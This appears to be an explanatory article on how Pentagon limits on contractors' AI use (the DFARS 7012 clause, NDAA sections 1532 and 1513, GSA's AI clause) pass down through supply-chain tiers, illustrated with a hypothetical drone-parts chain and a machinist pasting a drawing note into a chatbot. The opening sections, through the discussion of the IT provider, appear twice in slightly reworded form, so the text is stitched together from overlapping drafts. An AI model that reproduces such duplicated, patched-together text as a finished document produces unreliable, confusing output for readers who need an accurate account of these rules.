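# AI Usage Restrictions in Defense Contractor Supply Chains

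## How does a Pentagon rule reach a subcontractor?

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) limits how the private companies it buys from may use artificial intelligence in their work for it. Some limits name a product or developer that contractors must keep out of their systems. Others cover software in general and restrict where a company may store or send government information, which can affect whether an engineer may paste a drawing into a chatbot. The Pentagon imposes these limits through its contracts, but many of the companies that make parts for it have no contract with it. They sell to a Pentagon contractor or to one of that contractor's suppliers, and a contractual limit binds them only if every buyer in between copies it into its own purchase agreements.

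The Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Roughly three-quarters of them are small businesses. To be effective, a rule about AI has to work in a good share of these 150,000 or so small firms.

### Tiers and the missing contract

A prime contractor, or prime, is a company that holds a contract directly with the government. The companies it hires are its first-tier subcontractors, the companies they hire are the second tier, and so on. A firm's position depends on the contract, so the same firm can be the prime on one program and a third-tier subcontractor on another.

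An ordinary contract binds only the parties to it, and lawyers call the relationship between them privity. The Pentagon has privity with the prime contractor but not with its subcontractors. If a second-tier supplier ignores a security rule, the Pentagon cannot cancel that supplier's order or withhold its payment, because both come from another company. It can put pressure on the prime contractor, which is responsible for the whole job. This arrangement is partly deliberate, because the government pays the prime contractor to manage suppliers.

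Some government powers over subcontractors do not depend on a contract. The False Claims Act, which makes companies pay up to triple damages for knowingly false claims on government money, can apply to a subcontractor whose false statement supports a prime's invoice. The government can also bar a company from federal work. Both powers depend on someone first finding out what happened.

The Pentagon ordinarily relies on flow-down clauses, which a contractor must also write into its subcontracts. Standard clauses come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers federal agencies generally, and the Pentagon's supplement to it, the DFARS, which adds defense rules. Contracting officers, who sign for the government, choose the clauses that apply and list them in the contract by number.

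### A chain of four companies

In a hypothetical case, a prime contractor has a Pentagon contract to build a military drone. It buys the actuators, the small motors that move the control surfaces, from a specialist manufacturer. The manufacturer does not cut its own metal, so it sends a drawing of the actuator housing to a machine shop with 40 employees. The drawing carries a marking that restricts who may see it. The shop has no IT staff, so it pays an outside provider a monthly fee to run its email, file storage and backups, and the drawing is stored on a server that the provider manages.

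The drawing has gone from the actuator maker to the machine shop to the IT provider, and the Pentagon has no contract with any of them.

### What the drawing is, in the rules' terms

Federal contract information is the broader and less sensitive of the two categories of unclassified information that matter here. The official definition, given in GAO's report, covers information that the government provides, or that a company generates for it, under a contract for a product or service, and that is not intended for public release. It excludes simple transactional data such as payment details. A delivery schedule for the housings would normally count. Companies that handle such information must meet 15 basic security requirements.

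Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Many technical drawings are CUI. Companies that hold defense CUI must meet the 110 requirements in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's NIST SP 800-171, which cover areas such as who can log in, what the system records and how the company encrypts files. Companies have scored themselves against these requirements and filed the results in a Pentagon database. A separate program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), was meant to check their compliance.

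The duty to meet the 110 requirements comes from one clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, which people in the industry call the 7012 clause. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July 2026 memo to the Pentagon's contracting offices, contains its wording. The clause uses the term "covered defense information," which means roughly CUI connected with a defense contract. The term includes both information that the Pentagon marked or identified in the contract and handed over, and protected information that a contractor collects, develops, receives or stores in support of the contract. Because of the second category, if the actuator maker's own engineers drew the housing for this program, the drawing can be covered even though no government official has ever seen it.

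A company under the clause must do a good deal more than lock its files. It must:

- meet NIST SP 800-171, in the version called Revision 2, on every system of its own that holds the information;
- report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it;
- keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give the Pentagon access for forensic work if it asks;
- make sure that any outside cloud provider holding the information meets security requirements equivalent to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline, a federal standard for cloud services, and follows the incident rules as well.

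### Following the clause down

Officials in the program office tell the contracting officer that the drone work will involve covered information, and the contracting officer makes sure the contract identifies that information. The contract would include the 7012 clause even without covered information, because the Pentagon requires the clause in all contracts except those solely for commercial off-the-shelf goods.

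Paragraph (m) of the clause requires the contractor to include the clause, "including this paragraph (m)," in any subcontract whose performance will involve covered defense information, or which provides transport or logistics support that the government has designated as critical. The contractor may change only the names of the parties. Because each copy contains paragraph (m), the requirement extends past the first tier of subcontractors. When the prime copies the clause into its agreement with the actuator maker, the actuator maker becomes obligated to the prime to include the clause when it hires the machine shop.

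The copying depends on a judgement at each step. Before passing work down, a contractor has to decide whether the information the next company needs "retains its identity as covered defense information." Suppose the actuator maker redraws the housing without mentioning the drone and sends the shop only dimensions and tolerances. Under the clause, the actuator maker decides whether that drawing is still covered, and should if necessary consult the contracting officer, with whom it has no contract. A cautious buyer will attach the clause to everything, so a small shop faces 110 requirements to make a bracket. A hurried buyer may leave it out entirely, and the rule then goes no further down the chain, without anyone at the Pentagon knowing.

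If every company copies the terms correctly, the machine shop owes the full set of duties to the actuator maker. If the shop stores the drawing carelessly, the actuator maker can demand a fix, cancel the order or sue for its losses. The prime has no agreement with the shop, so it can act only against the actuator maker, and the Pentagon can act only against the prime. Enforcement therefore requires each company in the line to notice the problem, care about it and be willing to disrupt its own production. An actuator maker with only one qualified shop for the housing may not want to cancel the order.

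A subcontractor at any tier reports a breach straight to the Pentagon, a shorter route than the remedies take. The Pentagon's system assigns the report a number, which the subcontractor must give to the company above it, and each company passes the number up until it reaches the prime. The clause does not require the subcontractor to share the report itself with these companies. A prime can therefore know that a breach occurred two tiers down but have very little information about it.

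The instructions attached to the Department of War memo require contracting officers to check, before starting a damage assessment, that each contract named in the incident report contains the 7012 clause. If a contract lacks the clause, the assessment may count as a change to that contract. The Pentagon's guidance thus treats cooperation after a breach as an obligation that must be in the contract.

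### The other clauses, and the IT provider

Each clause has its own rule for which subcontracts it must flow down to. The clause on telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE and certain other suppliers must go into all subcontracts. The clause that gives government assessors access to a company's facilities, systems and staff to check it against NIST SP 800-171 must go into all subcontracts except those for off-the-shelf goods. The clause against releasing unclassified contract information outside the company requires "a similar requirement" in each subcontract, and a subcontractor that wants permission to release something must ask through the prime. When a contract includes the CMMC clause, that clause must go into subcontracts that involve federal contract information or CUI, and the company awarding the subcontract must first confirm the subcontractor's CMMC status.

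The supply-chain-risk clause, DFARS 252.239-7018, requires contractors to mitigate supply chain risk but has no flow-down paragraph obliging them to pass that duty on to subcontractors. It applies to information technology for national security systems, a category that includes equipment integral to weapons. To reach the lower tiers, a small group of senior Pentagon officials may direct a prime contractor to exclude a particular source from consideration for a subcontract. They first need a risk assessment, a written determination and notice to Congress.

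It is unclear whether the IT provider's service agreement with the machine shop is a subcontract. The provider makes no part of the drone and may serve clients outside defense on the same terms. Paragraph (m) covers subcontracts "or similar contractual instruments" whose performance will involve covered information, and whether that includes a general monthly service the shop would buy with or without defense work could be argued either way. The clauses on telecommunications equipment and government assessments use broader wording, "all subcontracts and other contractual instruments," which covers the agreement if read literally. I doubt many 40-person shops have read them that way.

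## How does a Pentagon rule reach a subcontractor?

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) limits how contractors may use artificial intelligence in their work for it. Some limits require contractors to keep a named product or developer out of their systems. Others cover software in general and restrict where a company may store or send government information, which can bar an engineer from pasting a drawing into a chatbot. The Pentagon imposes these limits through its contracts, but many companies that make parts for it have no contract with it. They sell to a company that does, or to one of that company's suppliers, and a contractual limit binds them only if every buyer in between copies it into its own purchase agreements.

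The Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Roughly three-quarters of them, or about 150,000, are small businesses, so an AI rule can succeed only if it works in many small firms.

### Tiers and the missing contract

A prime contractor, or prime, is a company that holds a contract directly with the government. The companies it hires are its first-tier subcontractors, the companies they hire are the second tier, and so on. A firm can be the prime on one program and a third-tier subcontractor on another.

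An ordinary contract binds only the parties to it. Lawyers call the relationship between those parties privity, and the Pentagon has it only with the prime contractor. If a second-tier supplier ignores a security rule, the Pentagon cannot cancel that supplier's order or withhold its payment, because both come from another company. It can put pressure on the prime, which is responsible for the whole job. This arrangement is partly deliberate, since the government pays a prime to manage suppliers so that it does not have to.

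Some government powers do not depend on a contract. The False Claims Act, which makes companies pay up to triple damages for knowingly false claims on government money, can apply to a subcontractor whose false statement supports a prime contractor's invoice. The government can also bar a company from federal work. It can use either power only after someone discovers the misconduct.

The Pentagon usually relies on flow-down clauses, which a contractor must also write into its subcontracts. Standard clauses are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers federal agencies generally, and the Pentagon's supplement to it, the DFARS, which adds defense rules. Contracting officers, who sign for the government, put the applicable clauses into each contract.

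### A chain of four companies

In a hypothetical case, a prime contractor has a Pentagon contract to build a military drone. It buys the actuators, the small motors that move the control surfaces, from a specialist manufacturer. The manufacturer does not do its own machining, so it sends a drawing of the actuator housing to a machine shop with 40 employees. The drawing carries a marking that restricts who may see it. The machine shop has no IT staff and pays an outside provider to run its email, file storage and backups, so the drawing is stored on a server that the provider manages.

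### What the drawing is, in the rules' terms

Two categories of unclassified information matter here. Federal contract information, the broader and less sensitive one, is information not intended for public release that the government provides, or that a company generates for the government, under a contract for a product or service. It would normally include a delivery schedule for the housings, but it excludes simple transactional data such as payment details. Companies that handle federal contract information must meet 15 basic security requirements.

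Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. It includes many technical drawings. Companies that hold defense CUI must meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They cover, for example, who can log in, what the system records and how the company encrypts files. Companies have scored themselves against these requirements and filed the result in a Pentagon database. In 2020 the Pentagon also set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to check their compliance.

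The duty to meet the 110 requirements comes from one clause, DFARS 252.204-7012 (the 7012 clause). The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memo to the Pentagon's contracting offices, contains the clause's text. The clause's term is "covered defense information," which is roughly CUI connected with a defense contract. It includes information that the Pentagon marked or identified in the contract and handed over, as well as protected information that a contractor collects, develops, receives or stores in support of the contract. If the actuator maker's own engineers drew the housing for this program, the drawing can be covered even if no government official has ever seen it.

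A company under the clause must do a good deal more than lock its files. It must:

- meet Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171 on its own systems that hold the information;
- report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it;
- keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give the Pentagon access for forensic work if it asks;
- make sure that any outside cloud provider holding the information meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, a federal security standard for cloud services, and follows the incident rules as well.

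### Following the clause down

Officials in the program office tell the contracting officer that the drone work will involve covered information, and the contracting officer makes sure the work statement identifies that information. The contract would include the 7012 clause even without covered information, because the Pentagon requires it in all contracts except those solely for commercial off-the-shelf goods.

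Paragraph (m) of the clause requires the contractor to include the clause, "including this paragraph (m)," in any subcontract that will involve covered defense information or that provides transport or logistics support the government has designated as critical. The contractor may change only the names of the parties. The quoted words extend the requirement past the first tier of subcontractors, where it would otherwise stop. When the prime copies the clause into its agreement with the actuator maker, the actuator maker becomes obligated to the prime to do the same when it hires the machine shop.

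Before passing work down, each contractor has to decide whether the information the next company needs "retains its identity as covered defense information," because that determines whether it must copy the clause into the subcontract. Suppose the actuator maker redraws the housing, leaves off any mention of the drone, and sends the shop only dimensions and tolerances. The actuator maker has to decide whether that drawing is still covered. Under the clause, it should consult the contracting officer if necessary, but it has no contract with that officer. A cautious buyer will attach the clause to every order, so a small shop making a bracket faces 110 requirements. A buyer in a hurry may attach it to none, and then the clause goes no further down the chain and no one at the Pentagon knows.

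If every company copies the clauses correctly, the machine shop owes the full set of duties to the actuator maker. If the shop stores the drawing carelessly, the actuator maker can demand a fix, cancel the order or sue for its losses. The prime has no agreement with the shop, so under the contracts it can act only against the actuator maker, and the Pentagon can act only against the prime. For the rule to be enforced this way, each company has to notice the problem, care about it and be willing to disrupt its own production. An actuator maker with only one qualified shop for the housing may not want to cancel the order.

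Incident reports take a more direct route than remedies, because a subcontractor at any tier reports a breach straight to the Pentagon, whose system assigns the report a number. The subcontractor must give that number to the company above it, and each company passes it up until it reaches the prime. The clause does not require them to pass on the report itself, so a prime can know that an incident occurred two tiers down but have very little information about it.

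The instructions attached to the Department of War memo require the contracting officer to check, before the Pentagon starts a damage assessment, that each contract in the incident report contains the 7012 clause. If one does not, the assessment may count as a change to the contract. On this view, the Pentagon is entitled to a contractor's cooperation after a breach only if the contract provides for it.

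### The other clauses, and the IT provider

Each clause has its own rule for flowing down to subcontractors. The clause on telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE and certain other suppliers must go into all subcontracts. The clause that gives government assessors access to a company's facilities, systems and staff to check compliance with NIST SP 800-171 must go into all subcontracts except those for off-the-shelf goods. The clause against releasing unclassified contract information outside the company requires a similar restriction in each subcontract, and subcontractors must go through the prime to request permission to release information. Where a contract includes the CMMC clause, that clause must also go into subcontracts that involve federal contract information or CUI, and the buyer must confirm the subcontractor's CMMC status before awarding the work.

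The supply-chain-risk clause, DFARS 252.239-7018, requires contractors to mitigate supply chain risk, but it has no flow-down paragraph obliging them to pass that duty on to subcontractors. It applies to information technology for national security systems, a category that includes equipment integral to weapons. A small group of senior Pentagon officials may also direct a prime contractor to exclude a particular source from consideration for a subcontract. They first need a risk assessment, a written determination and notice to Congress.

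The IT provider makes no part of the drone and may serve a dentist and two law firms on the same terms, so it is unclear whether its agreement with the machine shop is a subcontract. Paragraph (m) extends to "similar contractual instruments," and it could be argued either way whether that includes a general monthly service that the shop would buy with or without defense work. The telecommunications and assessment clauses have broader wording, "all subcontracts and other contractual instruments," which covers the agreement if read literally, though few 40-person shops are likely to have read it that way.

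The 7012 clause reaches the IT provider by another path. It covers any unclassified system that holds covered information and that is "owned, or operated by or for, a contractor." That includes the server holding the drawing, whoever runs it, so the shop must make sure the server meets the 110 requirements. If the IT provider keeps the files in its own cloud or a rented one, the FedRAMP rule applies, and the shop must "require and ensure" that the cloud company complies. The same rule applies to an AI assistant that runs in a vendor's cloud, once someone gives it the drawing. The 40-person shop must therefore supervise the security of a firm that may be many times its size.

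| Company | Its customer | What binds it | Who can enforce that contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | The Pentagon | The 7012, telecommunications, disclosure and assessment clauses; the CMMC and supply-chain-risk clauses where they apply | The Pentagon |
| Actuator maker | The prime | Copies of the same clauses, except the one on supply chain risk | The prime |
| Machine shop | The actuator maker | Copies of the copies | The actuator maker |
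| IT provider | The machine shop | Whatever the shop wrote into the service agreement | The machine shop |

The Pentagon presses prime contractors to check suppliers further down the chain. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees Pentagon contracts, reviews how large contractors choose and manage their suppliers. It revised the guidebook for those reviews to require contractors to "validate" their subcontractors' information systems, according to PubK's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, a trade news page. Primes have limited means of doing so. The assessment clause lets Pentagon personnel see the scores in the Pentagon's database and lets each company see its own. It doesn't give contractors access to their suppliers' scores, so they have to take a supplier's word or ask for proof.

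### New numbers for old clauses

These clauses have two sets of numbers because in 2025 the Trump administration began rewriting the federal purchasing rules to cut them down. The Pentagon put its part into effect through class deviations, which are memos telling contracting officers to use different text from the published rules. It first issued the deviation for DFARS Part 240, which now contains the information-security and supply-chain rules, on December 18, 2025. HKA's *Government Contracts*, a consulting firm's update, reports 31 deviations in the first batch, effective February 1, 2026, with formal proposed rules to follow during the year.

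The security duties changed little. The law firm Miles & Stockbridge's guide, *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, lists the main moves, and the July memo uses the same clause numbers.

| Subject | Old number | Number since the overhaul |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 basic requirements for federal contract information | FAR 52.204-21 | FAR 52.240-93 |
| Government-wide ban on Huawei, ZTE and similar equipment | FAR 52.204-25 | FAR 52.240-91 |
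| Protecting defense CUI and reporting incidents | DFARS 252.204-7012 | Unchanged |
| Notice that bidders need a current NIST SP 800-171 score | DFARS 252.204-7019 | Deleted |
| Government assessments against NIST SP 800-171 | DFARS 252.204-7020 | DFARS 252.240-7997 |
| CMMC | DFARS 252.204-7021 | Unchanged |
| Release of unclassified contract information | DFARS 252.204-7000 | Unchanged |
| Defense ban on Huawei, ZTE and similar equipment | DFARS 252.204-7018 | Unchanged |
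| Supply chain risk | DFARS 252.239-7018 | Unchanged |

The Pentagon has kept revising the Part 240 memo. Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause*, a blog post by a company that sells compliance software, describes Revision 3, dated September 3, 2026. According to the post, the revision leaves the 7012 clause in force and keeps the numbers of the assessment and CMMC clauses. It also adds DFARS 252.240-7992, a clause aimed at companies that sell the personal data of Pentagon employees.

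Because deviations are temporary and older contracts keep their old text until someone modifies them, Miles & Stockbridge expects contractors to see a mix of old and new clauses for some time. A machine shop with two defense customers may get the same obligation under two different clause numbers. Some of the drafting is also confusing. In the July memo, the defense telecommunications clause still refers readers to DFARS 204.2104 for waivers, although the waiver rule is now at 240.270-5. In the clause on Chinese military companies, the flow-down instruction is in paragraph (d) but tells contractors to copy "this paragraph (e)."

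## Which restrictions on AI tools apply to defense contractors?

None of the clauses in the drone contract mentions artificial intelligence. According to an article in the National Law Review, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and most agency supplements do not generally ban AI, so contractors may use it on federal work in most circumstances. Congress and the agencies have instead written narrower limits, at different times and for different reasons.

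Some restrictions ban the products of a named developer. Others limit what information a company may put into any AI tool. The rest place duties on companies that supply AI to the government. A machine shop that uses a chatbot to write quotes has to consider the product bans and data limits, while a company that sells the Pentagon a chatbot also has to consider the supplier duties.

| Rule | What it restricts or requires | Whom it binds | Flow-down | Proof it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
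|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, FY2026 defense authorization act (product ban) | No DeepSeek or High Flyer AI in Pentagon contract work | Companies with a Pentagon contract | None in the text | None | In force since January; apparently no contract clause |
| The 7012 clause (data limit) | No CUI in an outside cloud service below FedRAMP Moderate or its equivalent | Contractors and subcontractors with defense CUI | Yes, wherever the CUI goes | A promise made by bidding; a self-assessment if the contract sets a CMMC level | In force |
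| DFARS 252.204-7000 (data limit) | No release of unclassified contract information outside the company without written approval | Contractors whose contracts include it | Yes, a similar term in each subcontract | None | In force |
| Section 1513, FY2026 defense authorization act (supplier duty) | A security framework for AI the Pentagon acquires | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host that AI under an agreement with the Pentagon | Not specified | Not yet set | Law since December 2025; apparently no rule yet |
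| GSAR 552.239-7001, the General Services Administration's AI clause (supplier duty) | Protection of government data in large language models | Contractors under GSA contracts | Yes, by role, through the model's supply chain | The contractor must ensure that the model meets the terms | In use since October |

### A ban on one developer

Section 1532 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from the Pentagon's own systems. The AGORA database of AI laws has the full text under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*. Since January 17, 2026, the section has also barred contractors from using such AI "with respect to the performance of a contract with the Department," which limits the ban to Pentagon work. For example, the prime contractor for a Pentagon drone may not use DeepSeek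 to draft a test report for the drone, but one of its engineers may use DeepSeek on a job for an airline.

The definition covers any AI developed by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, or by High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. It also covers AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly holds at least 20 percent. A start-up's AI would count even if High Flyer had invested in the company for only a 5 percent share, because High Flyer would have funded it.

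Section 1532 restricts AI based on who developed it, regardless of where it runs. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights (the numbers that training produces), so anyone can run the models in an American data center or on a laptop with no internet connection. Section 1532 bars those copies too. It also covers "successor" AI but does not define the term. A new DeepSeek version under another name is surely a successor. It is much less clear whether the term covers a model that an American company made by retraining DeepSeek's weights, since DeepSeek did not develop the result.

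A contractor may not know which model it is using, because software companies build other firms' models into their products. The law firm Freshfields advises that the definition calls for checking an AI product's origins and ownership. Section 1532 has no exception for a contractor that checked but got a wrong answer. By contrast, the Pentagon's rule against hiring firms that use lobbyists for Chinese military companies excuses a bidder that made "reasonable inquiries."

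The section also creates a wider category, the "covered artificial intelligence company." It includes AI companies on two US government lists, companies based in a covered nation (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*), and companies under those countries' unmitigated control or influence. The Secretary had to *consider* guidance removing these companies' AI from Pentagon systems, and contractors must stop using a covered company's AI only if the Secretary issues guidance that covers it. Summaries tend to confuse this category with the narrower one. AGORA's, for example, describes contractors as barred from covered companies' AI within 30 days of enactment, which the enacted text does not require.

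Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, fits the definition of a covered AI company because the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company. The July 2026 Department of War memo, which set out the text of DFARS Part 240 until a revision in September, records this listing. A court order in July temporarily lifted one consequence of the listing, under the law on lobbyists, and left the rest in place. The memo contains no guidance under section 1532 that would stop a contractor from using Qwen. Since June 30, a separate rule has barred the Pentagon from awarding new contracts to Chinese military companies, but it doesn't affect which chatbot a contractor's staff use.

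### Does section 1532 reach subcontractors?

Section 1532's ban probably does not cover the actuator maker or the machine shop. It applies to a contractor during its performance "under a contract with the Department of Defense," and neither company has such a contract. Purchasing rules that are meant to cover subcontractors do so explicitly. For example, the ban on buying munitions-list items from Chinese military companies applies to purchases "through a contract or subcontract at any tier." Section 1532 has no such wording and no flow-down paragraph. One could argue that a prime "uses" DeepSeek when its supplier does the drone work with it, but that reads the verb too broadly. A careful prime would write its own ban into its purchase orders.

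The Pentagon could settle the point with a contract clause, most naturally in DFARS Part 240. The July text has no clause implementing section 1532, and none appears to have been added since. The newest statute the memo lists as a basis for its rules on Chinese military companies is the fiscal 2025 act.

The statute applies to contractors directly, so I would not advise a prime to treat the ban as optional even though no contract clause implements it. The lack of a clause does weaken enforcement. The section sets no penalty and requires no certificate. Courts sometimes read a mandatory clause into a contract that omits it, but no such clause exists here. The Secretary may waive the ban case by case for research, national security testing, operational military activities or mission-critical functions.

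The Pentagon has used another power, the supply-chain-risk designation, against an American developer, Anthropic, and older laws ban products from Huawei, Kaspersky and TikTok's owner. All of these rules restrict products based on who makes them, so a contractor could comply with all of them and still send a controlled drawing to a third party's server.

### Why the 7012 clause already restricts public chatbots

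The Pentagon wrote the cloud paragraph of the 7012 clause years before ChatGPT existed. It restricts chatbots anyway, by the following steps.

1. A note on a controlled drawing is covered defense information. The clause protects technical information that has a military application and is subject to controls on its distribution. Its examples include engineering drawings and the specifications and process sheets that go with them. Retyping one line of the drawing does not remove the protection.
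2. A public chatbot is an outside cloud service. The user types into a browser or a phone app, and the model runs on the vendor's servers. The clause does not define "external cloud service provider," but it would be hard to write a sensible definition that left chatbots out.
3. The rule applies when a contractor uses such a service to "store, process, or transmit" covered information. A model has to process a prompt in order to answer it. A vendor's promise to delete conversations, or to keep them out of its training data, therefore does not solve the problem.
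4. The contractor must then ensure that the vendor meets the FedRAMP Moderate baseline (more than 300 controls) or its equivalent, and that it follows the clause's incident rules.
5. A consumer account comes with the vendor's standard terms, which a 40-person shop cannot renegotiate. The shop has no way to ensure any of this, so it may not use the account for CUI.

FedRAMP authorizes individual services, so a vendor's government edition may qualify even if the app of the same name on an employee's phone does not. Under a December 2023 memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer, a service without an authorization counts as equivalent only if an outside assessor confirms that it meets the whole baseline.

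The argument is most open to challenge at the word "intends." The cloud paragraph applies if the contractor "intends to use" an outside provider for covered information. A shop with a written policy against chatbots can reply that it had no such intention and that one employee broke the rules. I think this is a fair reading, but it doesn't help the shop much. The shop must still meet the 110 requirements on the computer that held the drawing, including controlling where CUI flows and the use of external systems. It would have to explain how an employee could move the note from that computer to a public website.

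A company can avoid the cloud paragraph altogether by running a model on its own server. The server then has to meet the 110 requirements, like any other machine that holds CUI. Here the product ban and the data limit can give different answers:

| Tool | May it receive a CUI drawing note? | May a prime use it on Pentagon work with public information? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot from an American vendor | No | Yes |
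| AI service at FedRAMP Moderate or equivalent | Yes, if the vendor also accepts the incident terms | Yes |
| American model on the company's own server | Yes, if the server meets the 110 requirements | Yes |
| DeepSeek model on the company's own server | The 7012 clause allows it on the same condition; section 1532 forbids it for a prime | No |

The table leaves out the Anthropic designation, which complicates the entries for American models. Oddly, the last row shows that the machine shop may run DeepSeek on a compliant server and give it the drone drawing if section 1532 applies only to the prime contractor and the actuator maker has added no ban of its own.

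### A drawing note in a chatbot

Suppose a machinist at the shop is working from the actuator housing drawing. One note specifies a coating and the diameter of a bore after coating. To find out how much larger to cut the bore before coating, the machinist copies the note into a free chatbot on a phone and gets a useful answer in ten seconds.

The 7012 clause probably treats this as a cyber incident, even though nobody has hacked anything. It defines an incident as actions taken through computer networks that result in a compromise of information, among other harms. A compromise includes disclosure to unauthorized persons, whether "intentional or unintentional," and it is enough that such a disclosure "may have occurred." The chatbot vendor is not authorized to receive the note, and its staff or systems may keep a copy.

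Once the shop discovers what happened, the clause first requires it to report the incident to the Pentagon. To file the report, the shop needs a special digital certificate, which a small firm may not have. It must also review its systems to find out which information and accounts were affected, and preserve images of those systems. The shop cannot image the vendor's servers, which hold the most important copy of the note. The actuator maker will receive the report number and may question the shop about the incident before placing its next order.

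A contracting officer may not treat an incident report, by itself, as evidence that a company failed to provide adequate security, and must consult the Pentagon's cybersecurity staff before concluding that it did. The company can still be faulted for whatever the Pentagon learns when it looks further. The 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers the incident, so if the machinist never mentions the chatbot, the shop may have nothing to report.

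The machinist could have legally asked a general question about how to allow for coating thickness. Without the dimensions or specification from the drawing, the question would have contained no covered information.

### Information that is not CUI

The FedRAMP rule does not apply to the drone's delivery schedule, which is only federal contract information. The 15 basic requirements for such information do apply. They make a company control its use of external systems and what it processes on publicly accessible ones, but they set no security standard for the vendor. A company could reasonably allow a business chatbot account for schedules and forbid a free one.

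The disclosure clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, is stricter as written. Contracting officers include it when a contractor will handle unclassified information that may be unsuitable for public release. The contractor may not release "any unclassified information" about the contract to anyone outside its organization without the contracting officer's written approval, and it must request that approval at least 10 business days before the release. The clause exempts information already in the public domain and projects that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.

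It is unsettled whether typing a delivery schedule into a chatbot counts as a release. The chatbot vendor is outside the organization, but so is the company that hosts a contractor's email, and contractors don't ask a contracting officer for permission to send email. If email hosting is not a release, entering the schedule into a chatbot whose vendor keeps the data private may not be one either. Entering it into a consumer chatbot whose vendor trains models on prompts looks more like a release, because the vendor is using the information for itself.

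### Security duties for companies that supply AI

Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces in full, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys and to require contractors to follow it. The protected technology includes a model's weights and source code, the data and methods behind it, and the software for testing whether it is trustworthy. The framework must address risks including poisoned training data, tampering, theft and insider threats.

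The requirements must increase with the risk. The framework must prioritize the most capable systems, which are likely to attract the most capable attackers. Its strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. The Secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

These duties fall on a "covered entity," a company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon. The machine shop with its chatbot clearly falls outside this definition. So does a cloud company that stores a model for a prime contractor but has no agreement of its own with the Pentagon. The section has no flow-down requirement, although the Pentagon could add one in the eventual rule.

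The Pentagon does not appear to have issued that rule, and the July text of DFARS Part 240 has no clause for it. Section 1513 sets no deadline for the rule. It required only a status update to Congress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026.

The statute allows the Secretary to amend the DFARS "or take other similar action," and it calls for a framework that extends existing ones, including CMMC, only "to the maximum extent feasible." Some accounts, such as the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *CMMC for AI?* (2026), make the route sound more settled by describing Congress as directing the Pentagon to put the framework into both the DFARS and the CMMC program. Since the Pentagon suspended CMMC's move to its second phase in July 2026, extending CMMC may have to wait.

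Until there is a rule, AI suppliers work under older terms. If a company runs an AI service in the cloud on the Pentagon's behalf, the 7012 clause refers it to a separate cloud computing clause, DFARS 252.239-7010. For other systems that a company operates for the government, the contract specifies the security requirements.

### The civilian clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, has moved faster. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for AI capabilities and defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. Industry objected to the draft's broad scope, its ban on foreign components and the unlimited license it gave the government, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*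 (2026). GSA published a much-revised version in June.

The June draft applied only where a large language model would process government data. It exempted models embedded in common commercial products and models incidental to the purchase, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. It barred the use of government data to train models. In place of some earlier sourcing rules, it asked contractors to "maximize" their use of models developed and run by US-incorporated companies.

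The Pentagon's 7012 clause should flow down to any company that receives CUI, whereas the GSA draft's flow-down was tied to the AI model. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the GSA terms had to reach developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including firms with no part in the prime contract. Each company took on duties according to its role. This would cover the company that actually holds the data, which a rule aimed only at the prime contractor does not. However, a small integrator, despite having little bargaining power, would have to persuade a very large AI developer to accept the government's terms.

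Robles (2026) reported in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* that contractors thought the June draft was better but still wanted changes. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of companies that sell to the government, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) on August 3, the day comments closed. On October 1, GSA issued the clause as a deviation that contracting officers can use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA adopted some of the suggested changes, so the terms in new contracts may differ from those in the June draft.

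The clause does not govern the Pentagon's own contracts, but a defense contractor may still be subject to it because the Pentagon also buys through GSA's contracts. The clause shows that an agency can go from a first draft to a usable AI clause in about seven months by using a deviation, the method the Pentagon has already used to rewrite Part 240.

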